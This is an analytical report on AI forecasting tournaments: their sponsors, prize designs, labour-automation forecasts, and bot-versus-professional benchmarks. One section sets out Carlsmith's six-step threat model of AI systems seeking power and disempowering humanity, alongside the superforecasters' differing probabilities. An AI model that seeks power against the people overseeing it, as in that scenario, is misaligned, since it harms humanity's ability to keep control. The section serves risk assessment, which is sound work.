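The Foresight Institute commissioned the 2025 AI Pathways Tournament, which was open to everyone and, despite its name, is separate from the 2023 workshop. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers had written two scenarios for the institute, based on interviews with experts. Foresight's *Two New AI Futures Mapped Out* describes the scenarios as plausible futures for 2035.

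In the "Tool AI" scenario, people get many of the benefits they hope for from AGI by building powerful systems that cannot act much on their own. In the other, "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many groups develop technology without central control and put particular effort into defence. Foresight Institute felt that people often mentioned these scenarios but rarely worked them out in detail. It consulted experts including Aguirre and Deger Turan of Metaculus.

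Metaculus' *Tournaments* lists 20 questions, based on milestones in the scenarios, and a closing date of January 2031. The scenarios run to 2035, so the questions can test only about the first half of them. The whole $5,000 prize pool was for the eight people who wrote the best comments by November 1, 2025, so accuracy earned no money. This suited Foresight, the client, which wanted to widen the range of futures that people discuss and did not name a policy choice that depended on the probabilities. Foresight does not appear to have published an analysis of the forecasts or said how it used them.

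The RAND x Metaculus Policy Challenge, which began in October 2025, had little or no AI content. RAND, a large American policy research organisation, advertised it through Middlebury College as covering geopolitical, economic, military, healthcare and social topics. RAND later gave North Korean nuclear tests, coups in Africa and Russian economic growth as examples from the 21 questions. AI is in neither list, though one or two of the questions may have been about it.

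RAND seems to have been more interested in finding forecasters than in collecting forecasts. Anyone could take part, but only undergraduates could win a share of the $10,000 prize pool. The rules (Metaculus, 2025) allotted $7,000 for accuracy and $3,000 for comments, which RAND's judges assessed partly on their usefulness to decision-makers. RAND would receive entrants' scores and anonymous answers to a registration form, but no individual forecasts. It offered selected participants career opportunities, including possible work as RAND Pro Forecasters.

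RAND asked about AI policy on its own forecasting site instead. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the United States government would, by July 31, 2026, implement new or expanded export controls aimed at the development of frontier models. Only legally binding rules that applied to more than one country counted. In its closing notice, RAND says that such forecasts informed its research and policy analysis, but it gives no example. It has now ended the forecasting programme, which was the most obvious place for the student winners to work.

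### What Open Philanthropy bought from superforecasters

One client, Open Philanthropy analyst Joe Carlsmith, has explained publicly how commissioned AI forecasts affected his views. He had written a report estimating a 5% chance that AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment's superforecasters to review the report and make their own predictions. The FTX Future Fund had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed.

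The superforecasters first wrote their reviews separately. Later they challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and they made their last updates in May 2023. Carlsmith's argument has six steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, compared the results:

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
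|---|---|---|
| Developers can build the relevant kind of AI by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| This leads to the disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, so they did not simply think that advanced AI was far away or easy to control. They disagreed with him mainly about whether failures would grow until humans lost power. A funder could direct research at that question, which a single probability of extinction would not have identified.

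Multiplying the superforecasters' six figures gives 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. The figures are medians, and the product of the medians for each step need not equal the median overall estimate. In a separate question, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. That question covers a longer period and assumes AGI arrives, but a reader who saw only the 6% would have a very different impression of their views from one who saw only the 0.2%.

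Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their view. He already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did, and the written arguments had not persuaded him much. He was also unsure how far to trust superforecasters' numbers on distant events, where they have less of a track record. The last step seemed to him largely a question of ethics, on which he had little reason to defer to forecasters. But he acknowledged that good forecasters' greatest advantage may be in how they weigh considerations, which is hard to argue about and may not show in their written reasons.

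## How does the 2026 Labor Automation Tournament work, and what does it forecast?

In the Labor Automation Tournament, forecasters predict how AI will change American jobs, pay and education up to 2035. Metaculus launched it in April 2026 with Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that helps donors fund science and technology, and the Schultz Family Foundation, the charity of former Starbucks head Howard Schultz and his wife. The tournament covers many of the same topics as Threshold 2030, but anyone can take part. The public Labor Automation Forecasting Hub shows the community prediction, which updates with each new forecast.

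The tournament has 93 questions, counting each date separately. Fourteen are about 2027, 40 about 2030 and 39 about 2035. The questions cover employment in 15 occupations, as well as wages, working hours, degrees, productivity and the use of AI. According to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, five Pro Forecasters also answer them and must explain their reasoning.

### A prize that arrives in 2036

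*Labor Automation Tournament* (christian, 2026) announced $35,000 in prizes. Eight people share $5,000 for comments posted before September 1, 2026. Metaculus judges the comments on their reasoning, whether or not the forecast proves right, and planned to pay these prizes by November. The other $30,000 rewards accuracy. Metaculus will pay $10,000 of it in 2031 for questions that close by the end of 2030, and $20,000 in 2036 for those that close later.

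The Labor Automation Tournament puts two-thirds of its accuracy prize money on its most distant questions, whereas the AI Progress Tournament offered no money for accuracy on its most distant ones. But entrants have to wait ten years for this money and trust that Metaculus will still be around to pay them. At 5% interest, $20,000 paid in 2036 is worth about $12,300 in 2026.

The scoring rules give people a reason to start early, because the time before a user's first forecast counts as zero. Suppose two people beat the crowd by the same margin whenever they are forecasting, but one starts at the beginning and the other halfway through. The latecomer gets half as many points and, if Metaculus applies its usual payout rule based on squared scores, a quarter as much money.

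That is a reason to enter a forecast in 2026, but not necessarily to spend hours researching it. A forecaster could enter a rough guess now and research the question carefully in the early 2030s, when there will be more evidence. The comment prize was the only part of the prize pool that paid for careful thought in the first few months.

### What forecasters expect

Metaculus (2026) publishes the details behind each median on a separate statistics page. On December 5, 2026, the main forecasts were as follows, with employment shown as a change since 2025:

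| Forecast | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | Middle half for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total US employment | 0% | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to 4.5% |
| Software developers | −1.4% | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to 4.9% |
| Financial specialists | −0.4% | −3.3% | −9.7% | −26.8% to 3.6% |
| Services sales representatives | −0.5% | −2.3% | −8.8% | −27.2% to 3.1% |
| Registered nurses | 3.5% | 7.7% | 11.8% | 1.4% to 28.7% |
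| New graduates' unemployment rate | 7.9% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 7.9% to 13.6% |
| Workers using AI daily | not asked | 51.7% | 66.9% | 50.1% to 79.3% |

The Hub has a chart of the "most vulnerable" occupations, the three with the lowest forecasts for 2035. After the first round of forecasting, Metaculus reported an expected decline of 17.2% for this group. The same calculation in December gives 9.6%. Picking the occupations by their forecasts tends to exaggerate the decline, since a few forecasters who happened to be pessimistic about a job can put it in the group.

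The first-round summary also called these jobs the most "AI-exposed", but researchers use exposure to mean how much of a job's work AI could do, not how much its employment will fall. Teachers rank high on that measure, but forecasters expect teacher employment to fall by only 3.3% by 2035 because they think schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers rank low, yet forecasters expect robots to replace some of them.

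New graduates face a difficult job market in these forecasts because early-career tasks are easier to automate than experience and judgement. In the first round, forecasters expected graduate unemployment to rise from 6% to 12% by 2035, but the December median is somewhat less pessimistic. Forecasters also expect 56% of new graduates to be underemployed by 2035, working in jobs that don't normally require a degree.

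Forecasters expect pay to rise even where jobs disappear. For instance, they expect the median wage of software developers to rise 9.7% by 2035. Frazier and Turan (2026) discussed this "wage paradox" on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. Part of the increase may come from lower-paid workers losing their jobs. If five programmers earn $60,000, $80,000, $100,000, $120,000 and $150,000, and the two lowest-paid lose their jobs, the median rises from $100,000 to $120,000 without anyone getting a raise.

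### AI at work and the AI Diffusion Index

The forecasts of daily AI use imply rapid growth. In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of American workers used AI in their jobs but only 15% used it daily, according to a Gallup poll covered in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). To reach 52% in 2030, the daily share would need to grow by about nine percentage points a year.

Forecasters raised several doubts on Metaculus' question *What will the percent of US workers that use AI daily be*. The spread of personal computers suggests a figure closer to 30% by 2030, and many jobs in construction, restaurants and hospitals offer few opportunities for daily use. Workers may also stop thinking of software as AI once it becomes ordinary, so a survey could show slow growth while actual use rises quickly.

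Metaculus had already tried to track AI's spread with its AI Diffusion Index, announced on July 14, 2025. The index has 21 questions on how quickly society will integrate AI through 2030. Metaculus lists it alongside similar collections on US democracy and readiness for AGI.

Two questions that appear to belong to this project attracted very few forecasters. Metaculus' *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025), about how many will call it "mature" in 2029, had three forecasters by October 2025. Metaculus' *What percentage of workers will report that they use AI daily* had 12, who estimated 71% for 2029. The tournament's 48 forecasters expect 52% for 2030, so at least one of the two groups is probably far off.

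### A gap of ten million jobs

At the launch, Metaculus highlighted a "six-point gap" between its forecasters and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US government's main source of employment data. The forecasters expected employment to fall by about 3% over a decade, while the BLS's *Employment Projections* (2025) put growth at 3.1% between 2024 and 2034.

Both numbers have since moved up slightly. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, has employment growing by 3.5%, from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. Applying the forecasters' median of −2.24% to the same starting point gives:

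170.3 million × (1 − 0.0224) ≈ 166.5 million

The gap is therefore about 9.7 million jobs. BLS projects a net gain of about 5.9 million jobs from today's total, while forecasters expect a net loss of about 3.8 million, so the gap does not mean they expect 9.7 million people to be laid off. The conversion is approximate because BLS counts jobs rather than people, and some people have more than one.

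The two numbers come from very different methods. BLS projects the labour force, assumes that technology improves at about its historical pace, and assumes full employment in the final year, meaning that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Its projection therefore can't show mass unemployment, however good AI becomes. If AI made every industry more productive by the same amount, the BLS method would show higher output and no change in employment.

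BLS describes its projections as a scenario rather than a forecast, and warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than before. Metaculus forecasters have to allow for everything that could happen, including recessions, new laws and rapid automation. They can also update their forecasts at any time. Metaculus contrasted this with federal projections, which it said came out every two years, but BLS publishes them annually.

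Metaculus treats the BLS projection as a baseline with little or no AI, which is roughly fair, though BLS makes some cautious allowances for AI. It projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, partly because of automation, and that AI will increase demand for data scientists and electricity workers. BLS also projects 7.3% growth in computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with a 10.4% fall in software developers.

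Metaculus forecasters and BLS disagree less about total employment than they appear to from the two headline numbers. The upper quartile of the Metaculus forecast is 4.5% growth, so forecasters give more than a one-in-four chance that employment will grow at least as fast as BLS projects. The lower quartile is a loss of about 19 million jobs.

### What if AI stopped improving?

None of the main questions mention AI as a cause. To estimate AI's contribution, Metaculus also asked for conditional employment forecasts, for example if AI benchmark scores stagnate, leaving AI at roughly its 2026 level, or if the economy keeps growing.

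| Condition | 2030 | 2035 | Forecasters for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.94% | −2.24% | 61 |
| Positive GDP growth | −0.41% | −1.18% | 41 |
| AI benchmark stagnation | 0.86% | 0.69% | 48 |

The main forecast for 2035 is 2.93 percentage points lower than the stagnation forecast, a difference of about 5 million jobs. The obvious interpretation is that further progress in AI will eliminate that many jobs. Forecasters also expect a small decline even if GDP grows, so they aren't just predicting a recession.

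The same subtraction shows that about half of the gap between the forecasters and BLS would remain even if AI stopped improving, which is a weakness in the comparison. In that case, forecasters expect growth of 0.7%, while BLS projects 3.5%.

Some of the remaining half could still come from AI. On the Metaculus question *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be*, forecasters noted that today's models will get cheaper and that developers will find ways to get more out of them. They also listed causes that have little to do with automation, such as demographic trends, low immigration and a possible economic crash. Metaculus largely rules out demographic explanations because the BLS baseline already accounts for an ageing population. But forecasters may expect a smaller labour force than BLS does.

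The 5 million figure is also a poor estimate of what better AI would do. The main forecast already includes some chance of stagnation, which dilutes the contrast. Suppose stagnation has a 20% chance, and treat the medians as averages to keep the calculation simple. The forecast for a future where AI keeps improving would then be

(−2.24% − 0.2 × 0.69%) ÷ 0.8 ≈ −3.0%

and the difference from the stagnation forecast would be 3.7 points instead of 2.9.

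As with the AI Pathways workshop's policy forecasts, the two futures may differ in more than AI progress. A crash in technology shares could both stall AI and cost jobs, and subtracting one forecast from the other would then make AI progress look less harmful to jobs than it is. Another Metaculus question, about stagnant AI funding, has the same problem, since some of its 28 forecasters compared that future to the dot-com bust.

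Different people also answered each question. Metaculus (2026) showed a difference of only 1.9 points on June 5, when both questions had fewer forecasters. Metaculus plans to publish a comparison that will probably use only the Pro Forecasters, which would at least remove the difference in who answered.

### Few forecasters and a long wait

In December, the questions had between 25 and 63 forecasters each, with a median of 38. That may be enough to get most of the benefit of averaging, if Prieto is right about crowds of 25, but newcomers can still move a forecast noticeably. Between June and December, the question on restaurant servers in 2035 went from 31 to 52 forecasters, and its median forecast went from 8.2% growth to a 1.8% decline. The forecast for total employment in 2035 barely changed, although the number of forecasters grew from 37 to 61.

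Forecasters also disagree a lot. Metaculus measures disagreement by how far probability would have to move, on average, to turn one person's forecast into the crowd's. For total employment in 2035, the distance is 11% of the question's range, or about 6.6 percentage points, which is nearly three times the decline they predict.

The Pros also disagree. Ľuboš Saloky expects employment to fall by about 11% by 2035, once people who have given up looking for work are included. Patrick Molgaard thinks the change could be slow even where AI can do the job. He notes that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve after 2010, when their technology was already practically obsolete.

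Economists and other experts seem less worried about jobs than the tournament's forecasters. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts expected rapid AI progress to eliminate around 10 million jobs by 2050. The loss derived by subtraction from the tournament's forecasts is half as large, but it occurs by 2035 and doesn't assume rapid progress. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the experts estimated AI's share of a fall in labour force participation.

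The 2027 statistics, most of which should come out in 2028, will do little to show whether the forecasters or BLS are more accurate. If growth is steady, the BLS projection implies that employment will rise about 0.7% by 2027. The forecasters' median is zero, but the middle half of their forecast spans 4.1 percentage points, so almost any plausible result would be compatible with both. Some occupation questions may also be hard to resolve, because BLS advises caution when using the occupation dataset to study trends. Metaculus has promised to convert any new job categories back to those of 2025.

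Metaculus built the Hub for policymakers, educators, employers and people planning careers. Metaculus thanks more than 30 people for their input, including staff of the OECD, the European Commission, Maine's community colleges and Washington state's student achievement council, but notes that this doesn't imply endorsement. The Hub includes separate forecasts for Washington state, where the median forecast is that technology employment will fall by 1.5% by 2027.

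There is no public example yet of a government or college changing a decision because of these forecasts. The BLS projections are much more established. State workforce agencies use them to prepare local projections, which policymakers use to decide which training programmes to offer and fund.

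## Why did sponsors begin to pay for tournaments between AI forecasters?

Until 2024, the sponsors of AI projects on Metaculus paid mainly for people's forecasts about AI. That year Open Philanthropy began to pay for a test of how well AI could forecast, when it recommended a grant of $532,400 for a series of tournaments comparing large language models with people.

The money came from an Open Philanthropy programme for testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In its request for proposals, Open Philanthropy complained that almost no existing benchmarks were designed to measure how well agents could do the difficult, open-ended tasks found in most professions. Forecasting is such a task because a forecaster has to find information, weigh it and commit to a number. The programme also funded a FutureSearch benchmark on geopolitics.

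In the 2020 contest, the funder could learn about AI from the forecasts themselves, whereas in the new tournaments it learns from the scores. The price of petrol in April 2026 reveals little about AI, but a machine's ability to predict it as well as a skilled forecaster is evidence of what such machines can do.

### Keeping people and old answers out

Researchers can test a forecasting system quickly on questions that have already resolved, but the model may have seen the answers in training or may find them in a search. Metaculus (2026) discusses AIA Forecaster, which had a Brier score of 0.108 on such questions, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111, but its developers found that later information had leaked into 1.65% of its search results. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, another study that Metaculus cites, found a 52%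 gap in Brier score when models were told to pretend they did not know the outcome.

Metaculus avoids the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Anyone can read the questions, but only bot accounts can forecast. The first tournament opened on July 8, 2024, with more than 300 yes-or-no questions, each open for 24 hours. That was long enough for a bot's maker to intervene, so at the start of 2025 Metaculus began opening questions at random times, some for only an hour or two. By spring 2026, a new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after 90 minutes.

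Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* requires "no human in the loop". Bots must post their reasoning with every forecast, and their makers must be willing to share the code or describe how it works. Makers may still improve a bot between questions, so the tournament tests engineers as well as models. To compare the models alone, Metaculus enters dozens of its own bots, most of which use the same prompt and differ only in the model.

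Ten paid Pro Forecasters answer about 100 of the questions each season, in a private tournament so that the bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, the Pros had three days to forecast each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of those three days, so they had slightly more recent news than Pros who forecast early and didn't update their forecasts.

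Metaculus ranks the bots by peer scores, taken at the moment a question closes. To compare bots with Pros, it combines each side's forecasts into one and calculates

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

for the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 75%, the bots' score is 100 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.75), or −22.3. Since early 2025 the bot team has consisted of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. Choosing them by their results on the shared questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky there.

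Related questions each count for less, because one surprise can decide several of them. Under the formula in Metaculus's plan for the series, each question in a logically related group of N has a weight of log₂(N+1) ÷ (N+1). Three such questions together count as 1.5 questions, and 64 questions on which team will win a championship count as about six.

### Prizes and donated credits

The first year had four quarterly prize pools of $30,000, or $120,000 in all. Metaculus raised the total to $175,000 for the second year, according to *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025). This covers three four-month seasons at $50,000 each and MiniBench, a $1,000 contest held every two weeks. The $58,000 advertised for spring 2026 matches one season plus eight MiniBenches. Metaculus renamed the project FutureEval in February 2026.

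OpenAI and Anthropic have kept donating credits since the first tournament, and by summer 2026 Metaculus (2026) also listed Google as a donor. The credits matter because a good bot calls a model many times per question. In autumn 2025 the 15 highest-placed winners spent about $1.40 on each question, or $560 for a season of 400. A company can afford that, but it might put off a hobbyist, and hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in spring 2026.

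The tournaments test the donors' own models. The donors can't influence how a question resolves, but their free credits may affect which models people build on. Metaculus's own bots are therefore better evidence of which company's model forecasts best. Among them, GPT-5.1 did best in the spring, but its lead over Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too small to be conclusive.

### From a clear human lead to near parity

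A negative score in this table means that the Pros were more accurate:

| Season | Bots entered | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 55 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 44 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | 45 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 96 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | 173 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
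| Summer 2026 | 274 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Metaculus based the first comparison on 113 shared questions, the one for the second quarter of 2025 on 93, and the one for spring 2026 on 99. The bots would score −20 if they gave 41% to every outcome to which the Pros gave 50%, and −1.25 if they gave 49.4%.

The bots' scores fell in early 2025, though probably not because the bots had become worse. Metaculus had just added numerical and multiple-choice questions, which were harder for them. In the second quarter they scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions and −32.9 on multiple choice. The Pros said they had also learned to work better as a team. Metaculus's GPT-4o bot fell from 4th of 55 to 82nd of 96 over the four quarters, although its model and prompt had changed only slightly. This suggests its competitors were improving, though rankings are a noisy measure.

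Metaculus's synthesis of 11 of its analyses, dated May 16, 2026, put the Pros ahead of the bots "by a large margin" in every quarter, but its newest comparison between the two teams was almost a year old. Metaculus also extrapolated the scores of simple bots, which use a single prompt, and expected them to pass the Pros around June 2027. But it estimated that good software around the model, for searching, checking and combining forecasts, improves a bot about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Together, the two estimates imply that the best bots would catch up with the Pros around September 2026.

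They were about right. Wilson (2026) published the spring results on September 2 in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. According to Metaculus, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to have larger margins when they won. The average difference was too small to rule out chance, and the bots were slightly ahead on numerical questions.

The summer results followed on December 1. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the Pros led by 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. Equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The interval in the table, which follows from that p-value, is wider than the spring interval, so the summer result is weaker evidence of parity than its smaller gap suggests.

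Neither team now has a measurable lead, but the best individual Pros still rank above the best individual bots. Four of them beat every bot in the summer, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The teams may have been closer than the individuals because the Pros can see each other's forecasts. If this leads them to make similar errors, combining their forecasts helps less.

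Results from other contests are similar. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to adjust statistically for the different questions since then. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on August 20 in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete directly with the site's users. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, a company that builds such bots, cautions that these tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons.

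Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disagrees. In *Not So Fast*, it reports that language models have not matched its superforecasters in client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It also points out that Metaculus's comparisons use only short-term questions.

### Hundreds of short questions on every subject

All 111 questions in the AI Progress Tournament were about AI or the AI industry, and some will not resolve until the 2030s. The spring 2026 bot tournament had 327 questions in 17 categories, including AI, elections and sport, all about events due between January and May. For example, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before March 15, which is a much narrower question than what the company will be worth in 2030.

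A benchmark needs questions like these because it has to produce a score while the models are still in use. It also needs a lot of them. In the spring, the difference between the two teams varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the Pros' true lead were 1.25 points, the number of shared questions needed for an average lead of that size to count as statistically significant would be about

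(1.96 × 18 ÷ 1.25)² ≈ 800

which is eight times as many as the Pros answered. A question about 2035 would contribute nothing for nine years, and by then nobody would be using the bots that answered it.

Metaculus produced some of the first tournament's questions by rewriting existing ones to resolve within the quarter. For spring 2026, it planned to take most questions from its regular feed, which allows a comparison with the community prediction. A program writes and resolves MiniBench's questions, about 60 every two weeks or 1,500 a year. Metaculus' *MiniBench* acknowledges that this lowers question quality somewhat. Automation probably also favours questions whose answers a program can look up.

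Bots can also exploit the format of some questions. On a question about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, a bot could put all its probability on whole numbers, raising its probability density at the true answer without knowing anything more about Airbus. People couldn't do this because they draw their forecasts as curves on a screen. Metaculus had to convert such questions to a format with separate outcomes.

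Metaculus launched the AI 2027 series and the Labor Automation Tournament while the bot tournaments were running, so short-term questions did not simply replace long-term ones. But a sponsor interested in AI policy learns little about policy from the short-term questions, because even those about AI mostly concern the next few months' news.

### Could machines answer the long questions?

The argument for using AI forecasters begins with their lower cost. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and thousands of dollars. At $1.40 a question, a bot could answer all 93 questions in the Labor Automation Tournament for $130. Updating the answers every month for ten years would cost about $16,000, roughly half of what Metaculus is offering people for accuracy.

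Bots also do the same research whether a question resolves next week or in 2035, so they don't need prizes for distant questions. Human tournaments have found such prizes hard to offer.

Metaculus's synthesis suggests using bots to forecast many small questions that together give a detailed picture of the future. One method is to ask a set of questions about next year, pick outcomes at random according to the forecast probabilities, and then ask what would follow in that imagined world. Repeating this many times produces a tree of possible futures. A think tank could use the tree to see which events tend to precede heavy job losses, which a single probability can't show.

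But nobody has shown that a model that forecasts accurately over three months will also do so over ten years. Researchers can't test this on old questions, because current models' training data includes the outcomes. A direct test would take ten years, and the model would be long obsolete by then.

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as those about the effects of a policy, than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement. AI systems might eventually help with the problem that undermined the AI Pathways workshop's policy forecasts, which was that a policy and an outcome could share a cause. Ten possible yes-or-no causes have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people to work through, but a bot could do it for about $1,400. At least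 one company already does something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works. The institute is testing causal forecasts on Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

AI progress may be the hardest subject to forecast. Alexander writes that both AI forecasters and the best human forecasters have underestimated it. In the summer of 2026, both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before it solved one. Some experts doubt that AI is a special case. If it is, the error would also affect forecasts of jobs and regulation in 2035, which depend on how capable AI is by then.

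## How do sponsors influence which AI questions are asked?

Sponsors have had a strong and fairly visible influence on which AI questions appear on Metaculus. No evidence has emerged that any sponsor directly changed the probabilities.

Influence over the choice of questions is easy to demonstrate with a sponsor's request and a matching question that appeared afterwards, although someone might have asked the same question anyway. Showing influence over the probabilities would require stronger evidence, such as a contract that gave a sponsor a say in the forecasts, or a resolution that went against the written criteria in a sponsor's favour. Researchers could also give the same question to two random groups of forecasters and tell only one group who was paying, but nobody appears to have tried this. The lack of evidence means little for private projects, because outsiders cannot see them.

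On public questions, software calculates the community prediction as a median, so a sponsor would need allies to move it, but only a few if the question has few forecasters. If nine people have forecast and three newcomers enter very high numbers, the median moves from the fifth-lowest of the original nine forecasts to halfway between the sixth and seventh (ignoring the extra weight for recent forecasts).

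Sponsors can also affect probabilities openly, through the material they give forecasters. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gave entrants in its chip tournament a primer written by one of its researchers, and the organisers of the 2023 AI Pathways workshop chose the scenarios that participants started from. This may well improve forecasts, but it means the answers are not completely independent of whoever chose the questions.

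### The list that Open Philanthropy commissioned

The best-documented case is the list of questions behind the Future of AI series. Open Philanthropy commissioned the list from Arb Research because it wanted more accurate models of future AI progress. The researchers were Gavin Leech, Nuño Sempere, David Mathers and Misha Yagudin. The list is usually called the "Long list of AI questions", and Sempere's copy is titled *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023).

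It has hundreds of items, on subjects from chip factories to treaties with China. Arb gave each item one to three stars for importance. It then marked most of the three-star items with what Open Philanthropy should do with them:

- **FT**: put the question in a forecasting tournament
- **UF**: treat it as unresolvable, or too hard to resolve, and perhaps hire a forecasting group to answer it anyway
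- **FE**: make a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a few guessed quantities
- **RP**: commission a longer research project
- **DG**: gather data, as Our World in Data does

An item could have several marks. For example, Arb gave both RP and UF to the item on how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040, since China probably won't publish the amount.

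Arb admitted that the line between tournament questions and unresolvable ones was "fairly arbitrary". It depended largely on whether anyone would set up a "resolution council", a panel that would settle questions by judgement. For instance, Arb proposed that the council rate European, American and Chinese regulation of AI on a scale from very lax to very stringent. Metaculus appoints panels for only a few questions.

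In the section on the speed of AI progress, Arb marked 8 of the 25 three-star items for tournaments, compared with about three-quarters of those in the section on regulation and corporate governance. It is easy to check whether a parliament has passed a law, but nobody publishes the share of human labour that AI could do. Selecting questions that suit a tournament therefore shifts attention towards governments and company policies.

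The contractors had their own interests. Arb suggested hiring a group such as Samotsvety, which Sempere belongs to, for the unresolvable questions. In a note on one item, the researchers wrote, "We (Arb/Samotsvety) might be interested in giving it a shot." They also thought the AI Progress Tournament had had limited success, and recommended that Open Philanthropy try Manifold, a rival site, if it had room for only one platform. Even so, the best-known use of the list was on Metaculus.

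### Questions built on the funder's own model

Fourteen of the items concern a model by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Cotra's 2020 report estimated the probability that the compute needed to build transformative AI would be attainable in a given year, as Rose Hadshar explains in an analysis for the Forecasting Research Institute. Cotra's best guess was a probability of about 46% by 2050.

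The model starts with a probability distribution for how much compute the training would need, which combines several hypotheses. It then estimates what a developer could afford:

affordable compute = spending on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar

Better algorithms reduce the compute required over time. Suppose that in a future year a developer can spend $10 billion and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, which gives 10²⁸ FLOP in total. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient, this is equivalent to 10²⁹ FLOP at the original efficiency. If the distribution gives a 30% chance that 10²⁹ FLOP is enough, the model's estimate for that year is 30%.

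Arb asked what values the model's parameters should take, including the cost of the most expensive training run in 2025, the doubling time of that spending, the halving time of compute prices, the limit on algorithmic progress and the weight of each hypothesis. Someone could look up the cost of the training run, at least roughly, but no event could settle the weights. A forecaster who answered the question about weights would be advising Open Philanthropy on how to adjust its model, and would have to accept the premise that the date of transformative AI depends mainly on compute.

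Arb's ratings complicate what looks like a clear case of a sponsor's assumptions shaping the questions. Arb gave one star to 12 of the 14 items and two stars to the other two. Those two asked for the probability that training a transformative model takes more compute than any of Cotra's hypotheses allow, which tests Cotra's model rather than assuming it is right. None of the 14 was important enough to be marked for tournaments.

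Cotra's model also affected other items. Arb gave two stars to a question on whether leading chips would be three-dimensional by 2031, partly because the model includes compute growth from new kinds of hardware. Other items measured progress by the arrival of "PASTA", a term that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, coined for AI that automates scientific research.

Metaculus influenced the list too. Several items build on its question about artificial general intelligence. For example, they ask how long after the first system meets that question's criteria AI would be able to automate half of all labour. Open Philanthropy was paying for questions that used a definition from Metaculus, and some of those questions then went to Metaculus.

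### From the list to Metaculus

Will Aldred, an AI forecasting research analyst at Metaculus, turned a subset of Arb's list into questions. The series opened at the end of January 2024, and christian (2024) publicised it on March 13 in *Announcing the Future of AI Question Series*. Metaculus has listed as many as 69 questions in the series, compared with 20 in July 2026. The higher number may count each date in a multi-year question separately. Even 69 is fewer than the 77 items on Arb's list that are based largely on one survey about how AI laboratories should be run.

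Metaculus says that most of the questions build on the list, while some were already on the site and happened to match. It does not say in its description of the series which question came from which item, so the pairs in this table go by subject and wording:

| Subject | Arb's item | Stars | Metaculus question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Will a leading laboratory lack one by 2026, 2030, 2034 or 2045? | 3 | The same for 2026, 2030 and 2036 |
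| Outside tests | How many laboratories will have let the Alignment Research Center examine a model before release by January 2026? | 3 | Will each of several named companies have its models evaluated before 2026? |
| Pauses | Will OpenAI or DeepMind announce a pause in large training runs by the end of 2026? | 3 | The same before 2026, with Anthropic added |
| EU AI Act | Will general-purpose AI face some of the rules for high-risk AI? | 3 | Will the Act regulate foundation models? |
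| Views on alignment | Will 85% of alignment researchers consider it solved by 2028, 2033, 2037 or 2042? | 3 | What share of experts surveyed in 2029 will consider the techniques sufficient? |
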